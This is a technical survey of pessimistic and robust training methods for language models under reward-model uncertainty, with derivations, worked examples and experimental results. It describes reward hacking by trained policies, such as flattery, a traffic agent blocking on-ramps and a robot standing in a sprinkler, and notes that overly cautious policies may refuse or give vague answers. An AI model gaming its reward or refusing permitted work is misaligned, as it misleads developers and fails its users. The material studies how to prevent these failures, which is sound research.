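An agent can sometimes avoid computing the worst case by learning during use. Wang and Si consider an agent that runs forever and is judged by its long-run average reward, while the true transitions stay fixed somewhere in a coupled set. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a policy that learns the transitions well enough is robust-optimal, but its losses while learning can be arbitrarily large. To limit them, Wang and Si design a policy that starts with the best behaviour for the worst model, continually tests whether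 the observed transitions fit that model, and switches to learning if they don't. The approach assumes known rewards, so it doesn't protect against reward errors.

### Single replies and agents

A language model that gives single replies belongs to the easier class. Its reply does not affect which prompt comes next, so the transitions are known and the developer can use any coupled reward set. Uncertainty about how often each prompt will occur adds little difficulty if the developer can list the possibilities. With only one step, the return is linear in the policy for each combination of prompt frequencies and rewards, so a finite list of combinations still gives a linear program.

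The linear program is too large to write down, because it needs a variable for each possible reply, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens to a single prompt. The convergence result of Kitamura and colleagues doesn't cover a policy that is a neural network, because it assumes that the developer can adjust the probability of each action in each state separately. Training against the worst of several reward models may work well, but neither result shows that it finds the robust policy.

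Evaluating a finished policy is far easier. The developer samples replies, scores each one with every reward function on the list, averages the scores for each function, and takes the lowest average. With 10,000 replies to independently drawn prompts, and scores with a standard deviation of 1, each average is accurate to about 0.01. Sampling error biases the lowest average slightly downward, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. For a set built from biases, the developer needs only the average of each feature under the new policy and the reference policy. A guarantee requires only this evaluation, so a developer can give a sound one without knowing whether a better policy exists.

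An agent that deals with users and software tools over many steps also has uncertain transitions, because the developer doesn't know exactly how people will respond or how often a tool will fail. If the developer also has several candidate reward functions, the problem has the same elements as the one in Kitamura and colleagues' second theorem. Their proof concerns agents that don't remember earlier steps, whereas a language model can usually see the conversation transcript, but the hardness result for policies with memory still applies.

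The developer can still evaluate the agent against a finite list of simulators and reward functions. For example, with five simulators of users and tools and 20 reward functions, the developer runs the agent in each simulator, scores the transcripts with all 20 functions, and reports the lowest of the 100 averages, one for each pairing. This covers every pairing of these simulators and reward functions, but no behaviour outside the five simulators.

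The appropriate set depends partly on how the environment can change. A coupled set of transitions assumes that the probabilities are fixed before the agent starts. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary can choose new transitions at every step after seeing the current state, a stationary policy's worst case is its worst case over the rectangular hull, so coupling no longer makes the guarantee less pessimistic. A tool with a constant failure rate fits the assumption of fixed probabilities. A user who changes tactics in response to the agent is closer to the adversary who chooses at every step, so a developer who expects such users should treat the transitions as rectangular. The reward model's bias towards flattery stays the same throughout the conversation, so a coupled set still suits that part of the uncertainty.

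## Penalising uncertainty response by response or for the whole policy

Developers of language models cannot compute the exact robust policy, so they build approximate caution, usually called pessimism, into training. They can lower the score of each response whose reward is uncertain and then train as usual, or they can penalise the whole policy according to how badly it would do across all prompts under a single unfavourable reward function. When reward model errors are shared across prompts, the same policy can score well under one method and badly under the other.

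### Lowering the score of each response

Response-level rules often replace $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y)$, the form given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Here $s$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Coste and colleagues' variance rule for ensembles has this form, while their minimum rule takes the ensemble's lowest score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, obtain both rules from one formula. Let $p$ be the developer's probability distribution over the possible rewards of a single response. An adversary can replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, but pays a price of $\beta$ per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The pessimistic score is

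$$\min_Q\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To solve this, let $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, a version of $p$ that gives more weight to low rewards. Substituting $\log p=\log Q^*+r/\beta+\log Z$ into the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z .$$

The divergence on the right is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the pessimistic score is the entropic formula

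$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions, the variance penalty is the first correction in a series, and the next term depends on the distribution's skewness. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing $p$ increases, so the adversary changes it less and the score approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum rule.

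Hahami and colleagues illustrate the differences with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score while two give it a low one. If the high scores are 1 and the low scores are −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| $\beta$ | Entropic formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the variance rule gives a score far below −1, the lowest score any member gave. At $\beta=1$ its penalty is too small, because it ignores the skew that the two low scores create.

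For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule. With five members, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 71 percent, and the later terms in the series are even harder to estimate. Reducing that error to 10 percent would take about 200 members. Applying the entropic formula directly to a few scores also tends to give a result that is too high, and therefore less cautious than intended.

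They set $\beta$ equal to the weight on the policy's divergence from the reference policy to avoid tuning another number, but they acknowledge that the two need not match. Developers have good reason to choose them separately, since the divergence weight limits how far the policy moves, while $\beta$ sets the tolerance for reward errors. With a divergence weight of 0.05, for example, using the same value for both gives $\lambda=10$, so a score variance of 0.1 would lower a response's score by one point.

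The penalty on uncertainty comes from the decision to guard against an adversary. Probability theory alone does not require it, since Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises a response's score. Guarding against an adversary is easiest to defend when training will search for responses that the reward model overrates.

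### One worst reward function for every prompt

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply pessimism to the whole policy. They assume the true reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $m$ features and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, $\phi$ can be the input to the network's last layer.

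The developer fits an estimate $\hat\theta$ to $n$ comparisons. Its precision depends on which features differed between the compared responses. Write $\Delta\phi$ for that difference and $M$ for the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ over the comparisons. If $M$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true weights lie in the set

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\kappa^2,$$

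where $\kappa$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(m+\log(1/\delta))/n}$.

Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the policy's average features over all prompts and $v$ a fixed reference vector, such as the average features of the reference policy. Because every prompt uses the same $\theta$, the worst case depends only on these averages:

$$\min_\theta\ \theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)=\hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-\kappa\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top M^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)} .$$

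The method chooses the policy that maximises the right-hand side. The penalty is the one for an ellipsoid, with the uncertainty now in the weights.

Suppose that $\kappa=0.1$, and that the two responses in a comparison differ in flattery 20 percent of the time, in stated confidence 0.2 percent of the time, and never in both. The penalty for raising the share of flattering responses by 40 percentage points is then 0.09. The penalty for raising the share of confident responses by the same amount is 0.89, because the comparisons contain much less evidence about confidence.

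To prove the guarantee, let $P(\pi)$ be the penalty on policy $\pi$, and suppose the true weights are in the set. The chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of any other policy $\pi$. The pessimistic value of $\pi$ is at most $2P(\pi)$ below its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at most $2P(\pi)$ below that of any $\pi$, so the data need to cover one good policy but not the bad ones.

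Simply maximising the estimated reward has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this approach has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n$ above one. The pessimistic policy's loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor.

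These results assume that raters' choices follow the true reward. If raters favour flattery, the penalty offers little protection, because it is small for any feature that the comparisons cover well.

With a neural network in place of a linear reward, the confidence set no longer has a simple formula. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a single reward model to be pessimistic about the policies that would exploit it. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the policy's average score under reward model $r$, $L(r)$ for the model's prediction loss on the recorded comparisons, and $c$ for a positive weight. They look for

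$$\min_r\ \Big\{\max_\pi\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+c\,L(r)\Big\}.$$

The first term lowers the advantage that any policy can gain over the reference policy, and the second keeps the reward model consistent with the comparisons. The method avoids retraining a policy at every step by drawing 64 responses to each prompt from a fixed language model and keeping the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower these winners' scores relative to reference responses, and repeats the process. Afterwards a developer can train a policy on the finished reward model in the usual way.

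Xu and colleagues prove that the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons, provided the model can represent the true reward. Their bound on the loss is too loose to use as a guarantee. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the loss can never exceed 10, but the bound for 100,000 comparisons at 95 percent confidence is above 70.

### Exchanging the minimum and the average

For any list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_N$,

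$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j r_j(x,y)\Big]\le\min_j\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_j(x,y)\big],$$

because on every response each member's score is at least the minimum. The left side is the response-level rule, and the right side is the policy-level rule for the same members. Taking the minimum separately on each response is therefore always at least as pessimistic. It amounts to a worst case over the rectangular hull of the list.

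In the example of 100 situations, suppose the developer's beliefs about the errors are correct and the developer samples five complete reward functions from them. The policy that always takes the risky action has these expected worst gains:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Lowest of five in each situation | Lowest of the five averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.66 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | −0.66 | −0.14 |
| 1 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

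The response-level result is the same at every correlation. The two rules agree only if a single reward function gives the lowest score in every situation, as it does here when $\rho=1$.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises a response according to how far its internal features lie from those of ordinary responses, allowing for the normal variation in each direction. The paper describes this penalty as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, but its proof, which assumes a linear reward, sets the minimum of an average equal to the average of the minima. In general the minimum of the average can be larger, so the proof derives only the response-level version of pessimism.

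The linear policy-level penalty measures how far the average response has moved from the reference average, whereas the response-level penalty measures how far responses lie from that average, on average. Suppose flattery is the only feature, worth 1 for a flattering response and 0 for a plain one, and 20 percent of the reference policy's responses are flattering, so the reference average is 0.2. A policy with the same share has moved a distance of 0, but its responses lie an average of 0.32 from the reference average, so the response-level penalty penalises it for giving varied responses even though it has not changed. If the share rises to 60 percent, the policy-level distance is 0.40 and the response-level distance is 0.56.

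A response-level rule is natural for a decision about one prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates a linear reward while allowing for differences in raters' reliability, including raters who tend to prefer the worse answer. It then calculates a confidence interval for each candidate answer's reward and returns the candidate with the highest lower limit. The returned candidate's expected loss compared with the best candidate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

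### Summing separate penalties assumes independence

Entropic penalties on total reward behave differently from minima. Hahami and colleagues define their adversary for one response at a time. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, extends their formula to many situations.

Let $G=g_1+\dots+g_n$ be the total gain over $n$ situations. Suppose the gains are jointly normal, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The entropic formula applied to the total gives

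$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-G/\beta}\big]=\mathbb{E}[G]-\frac{n\sigma^2}{2\beta}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

Applying the formula to each situation and adding the results gives a penalty of $n\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The joint penalty is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times as large, so the two are equal only if $\rho=0$. For independent errors of any distribution, $\mathbb{E}[e^{-G/\beta}]$ is a product of separate expectations, so its logarithm is a sum and the two methods agree. A developer who adds up separate penalties therefore treats the errors as independent.

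In the running example, $n=100$, $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.3$, so the joint penalty is 30.7 times the sum of the separate penalties. With $\beta=10$, the separate penalties subtract 0.05 per situation and leave a gain of 0.45, so the risky action scores higher than the safe one. The joint penalty subtracts 1.54 per situation, which turns the gain into a loss of 1.04 and makes the safe action score higher.

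The difference arises because the joint calculation penalises the adversary once for a change that affects all 100 situations, while separate penalties apply again in each one. In the joint calculation, raising the mean of the shared component $c$ by $t$ standard deviations incurs a penalty of $\beta t^2/2$ and lowers the total gain by $100\sqrt{0.3}\,t$, or $54.8\,t$. The adversary's best choice is $t=5.48$, which lowers the pessimistic total by 150 after accounting for the penalty. Shifting the 100 separate parts lowers it by another 3.5.

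This is why separating the situations has opposite effects on minima and on entropic penalties. Under the minimum rule, the adversary can make changes without penalty, so choosing separately in each situation only gives it more freedom. When each change is penalised, choosing separately increases the penalty the adversary incurs for a shared error.

The joint penalty can also be far too cautious. A shared error of 5.48 standard deviations has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. With 10,000 situations and $\beta$ still at 10, the penalty per situation rises from 1.54 to about 150. A fixed $\beta$ for total reward therefore makes little sense unless the developer states how many situations the total includes.

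### Which total the risk tolerance concerns

Applying the same $\beta$ to the average gain instead gives a penalty of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

This is never larger than the separate penalty of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the order reverses.

| What $\beta=10$ applies to | Penalty per situation | Gain after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each situation separately | 0.05 | 0.45 |
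| The total over 100 situations | 1.54 | −1.04 |
| The average over 100 situations | 0.015 | 0.48 |

A $\beta$ of 10 for the average is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1,000 for the total, so the designer has to specify whether the risk tolerance applies to the average or the total before choosing a number.

Because $\beta$ is in units of reward, the designer can choose it by considering a simple bet. Someone with $\beta=10$ would give up 4.3 points to avoid a coin toss between gaining and losing 10. A 10-point stake is moderate when the expected total gain is 50, but very large when the expected average gain is 0.5. To match the ellipsoid's 95 percent guarantee of −0.41 in this example, the designer would need a $\beta$ of about 0.17 for the average gain.

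A company that could face a product recall if its system does badly overall should apply its risk tolerance to the total or average across responses. If each error harms only the user who receives it and the harms do not compound, penalising each response separately may express the developer's aims correctly, though it still does not bound the total.

A developer can apply the joint penalty during training by adjusting the deductions from individual scores as the policy changes. Let $w$ be the policy's change in occupancy from the reference policy. The penalty on the average is $w^\top\Sigma w/(2\beta)$, and its slope with respect to response $i$ is $(\Sigma w)_i/\beta$. Training should therefore deduct from each response's score the covariance between that response's error and the error in the policy's overall improvement, divided by $\beta$. With several reward models, the developer can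 estimate this covariance from a batch of responses, using each model's score for the response and the same model's estimate of the average improvement. The estimate misses any error that all the models share.

Suppose flattery raises the predicted reward by 0.3, the possible bias has a standard deviation of 1, and plain responses have no uncertainty. With $\beta=1$, a response-level variance penalty deducts 0.5 from the reward of every flattering response. Training then removes all flattery, even though 20 percent of the reference policy's responses were flattering. The joint penalty's deduction starts at zero and grows by 0.1 for every 10 percentage points that the share of flattering responses rises. Training stops when the deduction reaches 0.3, at a share of 50 percent.

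### Experiments with pessimistic selection and training

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, test a response-level penalty that doesn't need an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract the squared error from its score. A 3-billion-parameter language model generates $N$ answers to each question, and the system returns the one with the highest adjusted score.

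They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward only, best $N$ | Reward only, $N=512$ | Reward and penalty, $N=512$ | Penalty only, $N=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
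| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward model completely, which suggests the reward model was misleading on those problems. Selecting by reward alone with a smaller $N$ also beat the combined rule at $N=512$ on both tests. A developer with some checked answers could therefore improve results considerably just by choosing $N$ well.

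Accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K at $N=512$, accuracy was 72.5 percent when the penalty made up 20 percent of the combined score and 81.0 percent when the penalty made up 80 percent.

Part of the improvement may come from recognising the required answer format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked 1,000 answers and put first a long, wrong one that did not follow the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A penalty on unfamiliar responses helps against such failures, but it is unlikely to detect mild flattery, which is common in ordinary responses.

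Xu and colleagues tested their pessimistic reward model on summarisation, using language models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared the trained policy's summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

| Reward model | With divergence penalty | Without divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
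| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Pessimism prevented the collapse that occurred when the policy trained on the ordinary reward model without a divergence penalty. But the ordinary reward model with that penalty did almost as well, and the difference of 0.6 points is too small to choose between them. The policy trained with both pessimism and the penalty scored 4.8 points lower than the one trained with pessimism alone.

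The results were clearer on a task where the system continued film reviews in a positive tone and the experimenters could measure the true reward exactly. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, against 91.8 for the ordinary method with a divergence penalty and 95.0 for the best alternative. When the system picked the best of several summaries, pessimism raised the win rate from 28.4 to 38.2 percent with 16 candidates, but only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent with 128.

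### Usefulness and the case for simpler rules

Miao and colleagues compared the ensemble rules more broadly, training four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of models trained using their own reward model, InfoRM, which filters out information irrelevant to the raters' choices. The table shows InfoRM's lead on requests for help, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. A smaller lead means the ensemble rule did better.

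| Language model | Lead over mean | Lead over minimum | Lead over variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 33.9 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 28.6 | 25.3 |

The minimum did best on the two Llama models and the mean on the other two. The same rules did best on prompts that tested harmlessness, so the pattern is probably not due to chance in a single set of prompts. The variance rule was never the best of the three.

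The results also show that caution can make a policy less helpful. An ordinary reward model with a divergence penalty roughly matched InfoRM on harmlessness, where InfoRM's lead ranged from −8 to 7 points, but trailed it by 47 to 61 points on requests for help. Adding the response-level penalty from Miao and colleagues to InfoRM avoided this trade-off, beating InfoRM alone by 15 to 26 points on harmlessness and 3 to 12 points on requests for help.

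The mean is a good practical starting point. It needs no estimate of the variance and no coefficient for caution, and in Afrin and Shihab's small test none of five alternatives gave significantly better answers. The entropic formula is also close to the mean when $\beta$ is large. The minimum has no coefficient either, but it becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores are independent and normal, the expected minimum is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.87 with 20.

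A developer can try the mean first, check the trained policy's responses against trusted labels, and add a response-level penalty only if it improves the results. The check also has to measure helpfulness, because a policy can avoid uncertain rewards by refusing requests or giving vague answers. None of these three sets of experiments trained a policy with more than 8 billion parameters, so the best rule for a much larger system could differ.

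Even if a response-level penalty improves training results, the developer still has to evaluate the finished policy under each complete reward function to get a guarantee for the whole policy.

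## Limiting how far the policy moves from known behaviour

The methods described so far all need some description of the reward errors, such as a covariance matrix, a list of biases or an ensemble whose members disagree. A developer who has none of these can still limit how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. Where the two policies behave alike, reward errors cancel when the policies are compared. If behaviour changes only a little, errors can therefore distort the comparison only a little, even when many situations share the same error.

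### From a limit on behaviour to a limit on error

Multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, and call the result $\mu$. Let $L(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ be the number of times as often the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ as the reference policy does. The average of $L-1$ under the reference policy is zero, so the reward model overstates the improvement by

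$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)(e-\bar e)\big],$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)^2\big].$$

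Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward error over the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. The bound has no term for the covariance between situations. It is the worst case over a coupled set that contains every error function with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The adversary reaches the bound by making the error proportional to $L-1$, so the error is largest where training has most increased the policy's visits.

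In the earlier example, training raises the share of flattering responses from 20 to 60 percent. If it does so on every prompt and changes nothing else, $L$ is 3 for flattering responses and 0.5 for plain ones, and $\chi^2=1$. If the reward model overrates flattery by 1 point everywhere, $\sigma_e$ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.4, which is exactly how much the reward model overstates the improvement. If the errors on flattering responses have the same size but are independent across 10,000 prompts, the bound is still 0.4, although the typical overstatement is 0.004. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are shared across prompts has to allow for an overstatement of 0.4 in both cases.

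### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measure the quality of a reward model, or proxy, $\tilde R$ by its correlation with the true reward $R$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if the Pearson correlation coefficient between $\tilde R$ and $R$, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is $r>0$.

This correlation is between two rewards for the same action. The correlation $\rho$ in the example of 100 situations is between the errors in two different situations, and $r$ reveals nothing about it. After scaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, one can write

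$$R=r\tilde R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $\tilde R$. At $r=0.8$, the proxy accounts for 64 percent of the variance in true reward. The other 36 percent could be noise scattered over thousands of prompts or a single feature such as flattery.

Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving, but a policy trained on speed alone learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moves freely and the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Their definition allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states that the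 reference policy never reaches, which suits this case because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely.

Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

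### The worst reward function at a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns the same assumption into a max-min problem. Its uncertainty set contains every reward function that, under the reference policy, has correlation $r$ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation. This set is coupled, like the ball that Gadot and colleagues study.

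The worst case follows from the decomposition above. The policy's true gain is $rg+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]$. Since $Z$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the proxy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1-g\tilde R)\,Z\big].$$

The mean square of $L-1-g\tilde R$ is $\chi^2-g^2$, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives a guaranteed gain of

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The reward function that attains it is

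$$R^*=r\tilde R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-g\tilde R}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}} .$$

This function lowers the reward of whatever the policy does more often than its proxy score alone would justify. The set is not convex because it fixes the variance exactly, but Liu and colleagues show that the solution is still the global minimum. The other constraints reduce the problem to minimising a linear function on a sphere, where the only local minimum is the global one.

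For $r=0.8$ and a normalised proxy gain of 1, the max-min bound is $0.8-0.6\times1=+0.20$ at $\chi^2=2$ and $0.8-0.6\times\sqrt3=-0.24$ at $\chi^2=4$. The earlier bound gives +0.19 and −0.25. Both bounds are positive exactly when $g^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so in this example neither guarantees an improvement once $\chi^2$ passes 2.78. The max-min bound is a little tighter and leads to a different training objective, but it does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

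The formula also gives the safest way to change the policy. If the scores $\tilde R$ are centred within each prompt and none falls below $-1/g$, a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by $1+g\tilde R$ has $\chi^2=g^2$, so the second term disappears and the guarantee is $rg$. Small changes of this kind always help if $r$ is right.

When the developer knows which features determine the true reward but not their weights, Liu and colleagues restrict the adversary to rewards that are weighted sums of those features. The policy then affects the worst case only through its average feature values, as in the linear method of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. The adversary's weights are also easy to interpret. In the traffic task, they show whether the policy depends most dangerously on speed, acceleration or the distance between cars. The linear variant lost some of its advantage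 when the true reward included features missing from training.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on the traffic simulator and four other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy doses insulin and the proxy prioritizes spending less on it. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the plants as watered. The last task trains a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and uses a larger one as the true reward.

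The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
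| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Most of the benefit in the glucose task comes from penalising occupancy instead of actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step chooses actions close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no type of penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in a problem with many steps. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives single replies, but an agent that works over many steps is more like the insulin controller. In the last row, which covers the single-reply case, the lead of $\chi^2$ over KL is within the variation between runs.

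These results used the true reward to choose the penalty weight, which a developer could not do in practice. They also depend on an estimate of $L$ from a separate network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies on the same tasks and compared them with ORPO. The table gives true rewards, measured against their own reference policies.

| Environment | Assumed $r$ | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
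|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five tasks. The linear variant reached −675 on traffic and −9.90 on the pandemic, the only tasks it was trained on. On the language model task, an ensemble of reward models reached 16.12, a smaller gain than either penalty achieved.

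The max-min policies did far better in the worst case than ORPO with its penalty weight set from the same $r$. Liu and colleagues measured worst-case returns in standard deviations of the true reward. The max-min policies' returns were −268 against ORPO's −51,300 in traffic, −63 against −292,000 in the pandemic, −1.7 against −255 for glucose and −1.4 against −9.2 for the tomatoes. The tomato comparison exaggerates the difference, because ORPO earned a true reward of only 0.16 at that weight, compared with 9.10 when better tuned.

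All of these worst cases are negative, however, while the reference policy's worst case is 0, since it has $g=0$ and $\chi^2=0$. A true solution of the max-min problem would score at least 0, so training did not find the robust policy in any of the four tasks. A developer who wanted only the guarantee would have done better to keep the reference policy. The experiments show that the max-min objective makes a trained policy much less exposed to a bad reward function, but not that the policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference.

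### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The usual KL penalty averages $\log L$ under the new policy, while $\chi^2$ averages $L-1$. The difference matters most for rare responses. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is 0.08, but $\chi^2$ is about 100. If the reward error has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the error on that response could be as large as 1,000, which would make the new policy's average score too high by 10.

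A KL penalty does give a guarantee when such large errors are rare enough. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\mathrm{KL}+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda e}\big].$$

If the errors average zero under the reference policy and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ then limits the overstatement to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, regardless of how the errors are shared. For the response that became ten thousand times as common, this limit is $0.41\sigma$.

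Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what can happen without that condition. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The proof uses a new policy that scores above $t$ with probability $c/t$, obtained by multiplying the reference policy's probability of every such response by the same factor. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. Suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and let $c=1$. The KL divergence of the new policy is then 0.013 for $t=1{,}000$ and 0.00003 for $t$ equal to a million. If the tail were exponential, $e^{-t}$, the divergence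 would be about 1 in both cases. If the extreme scores are pure error and the true reward has light tails, the true reward stays close to that of the reference policy while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

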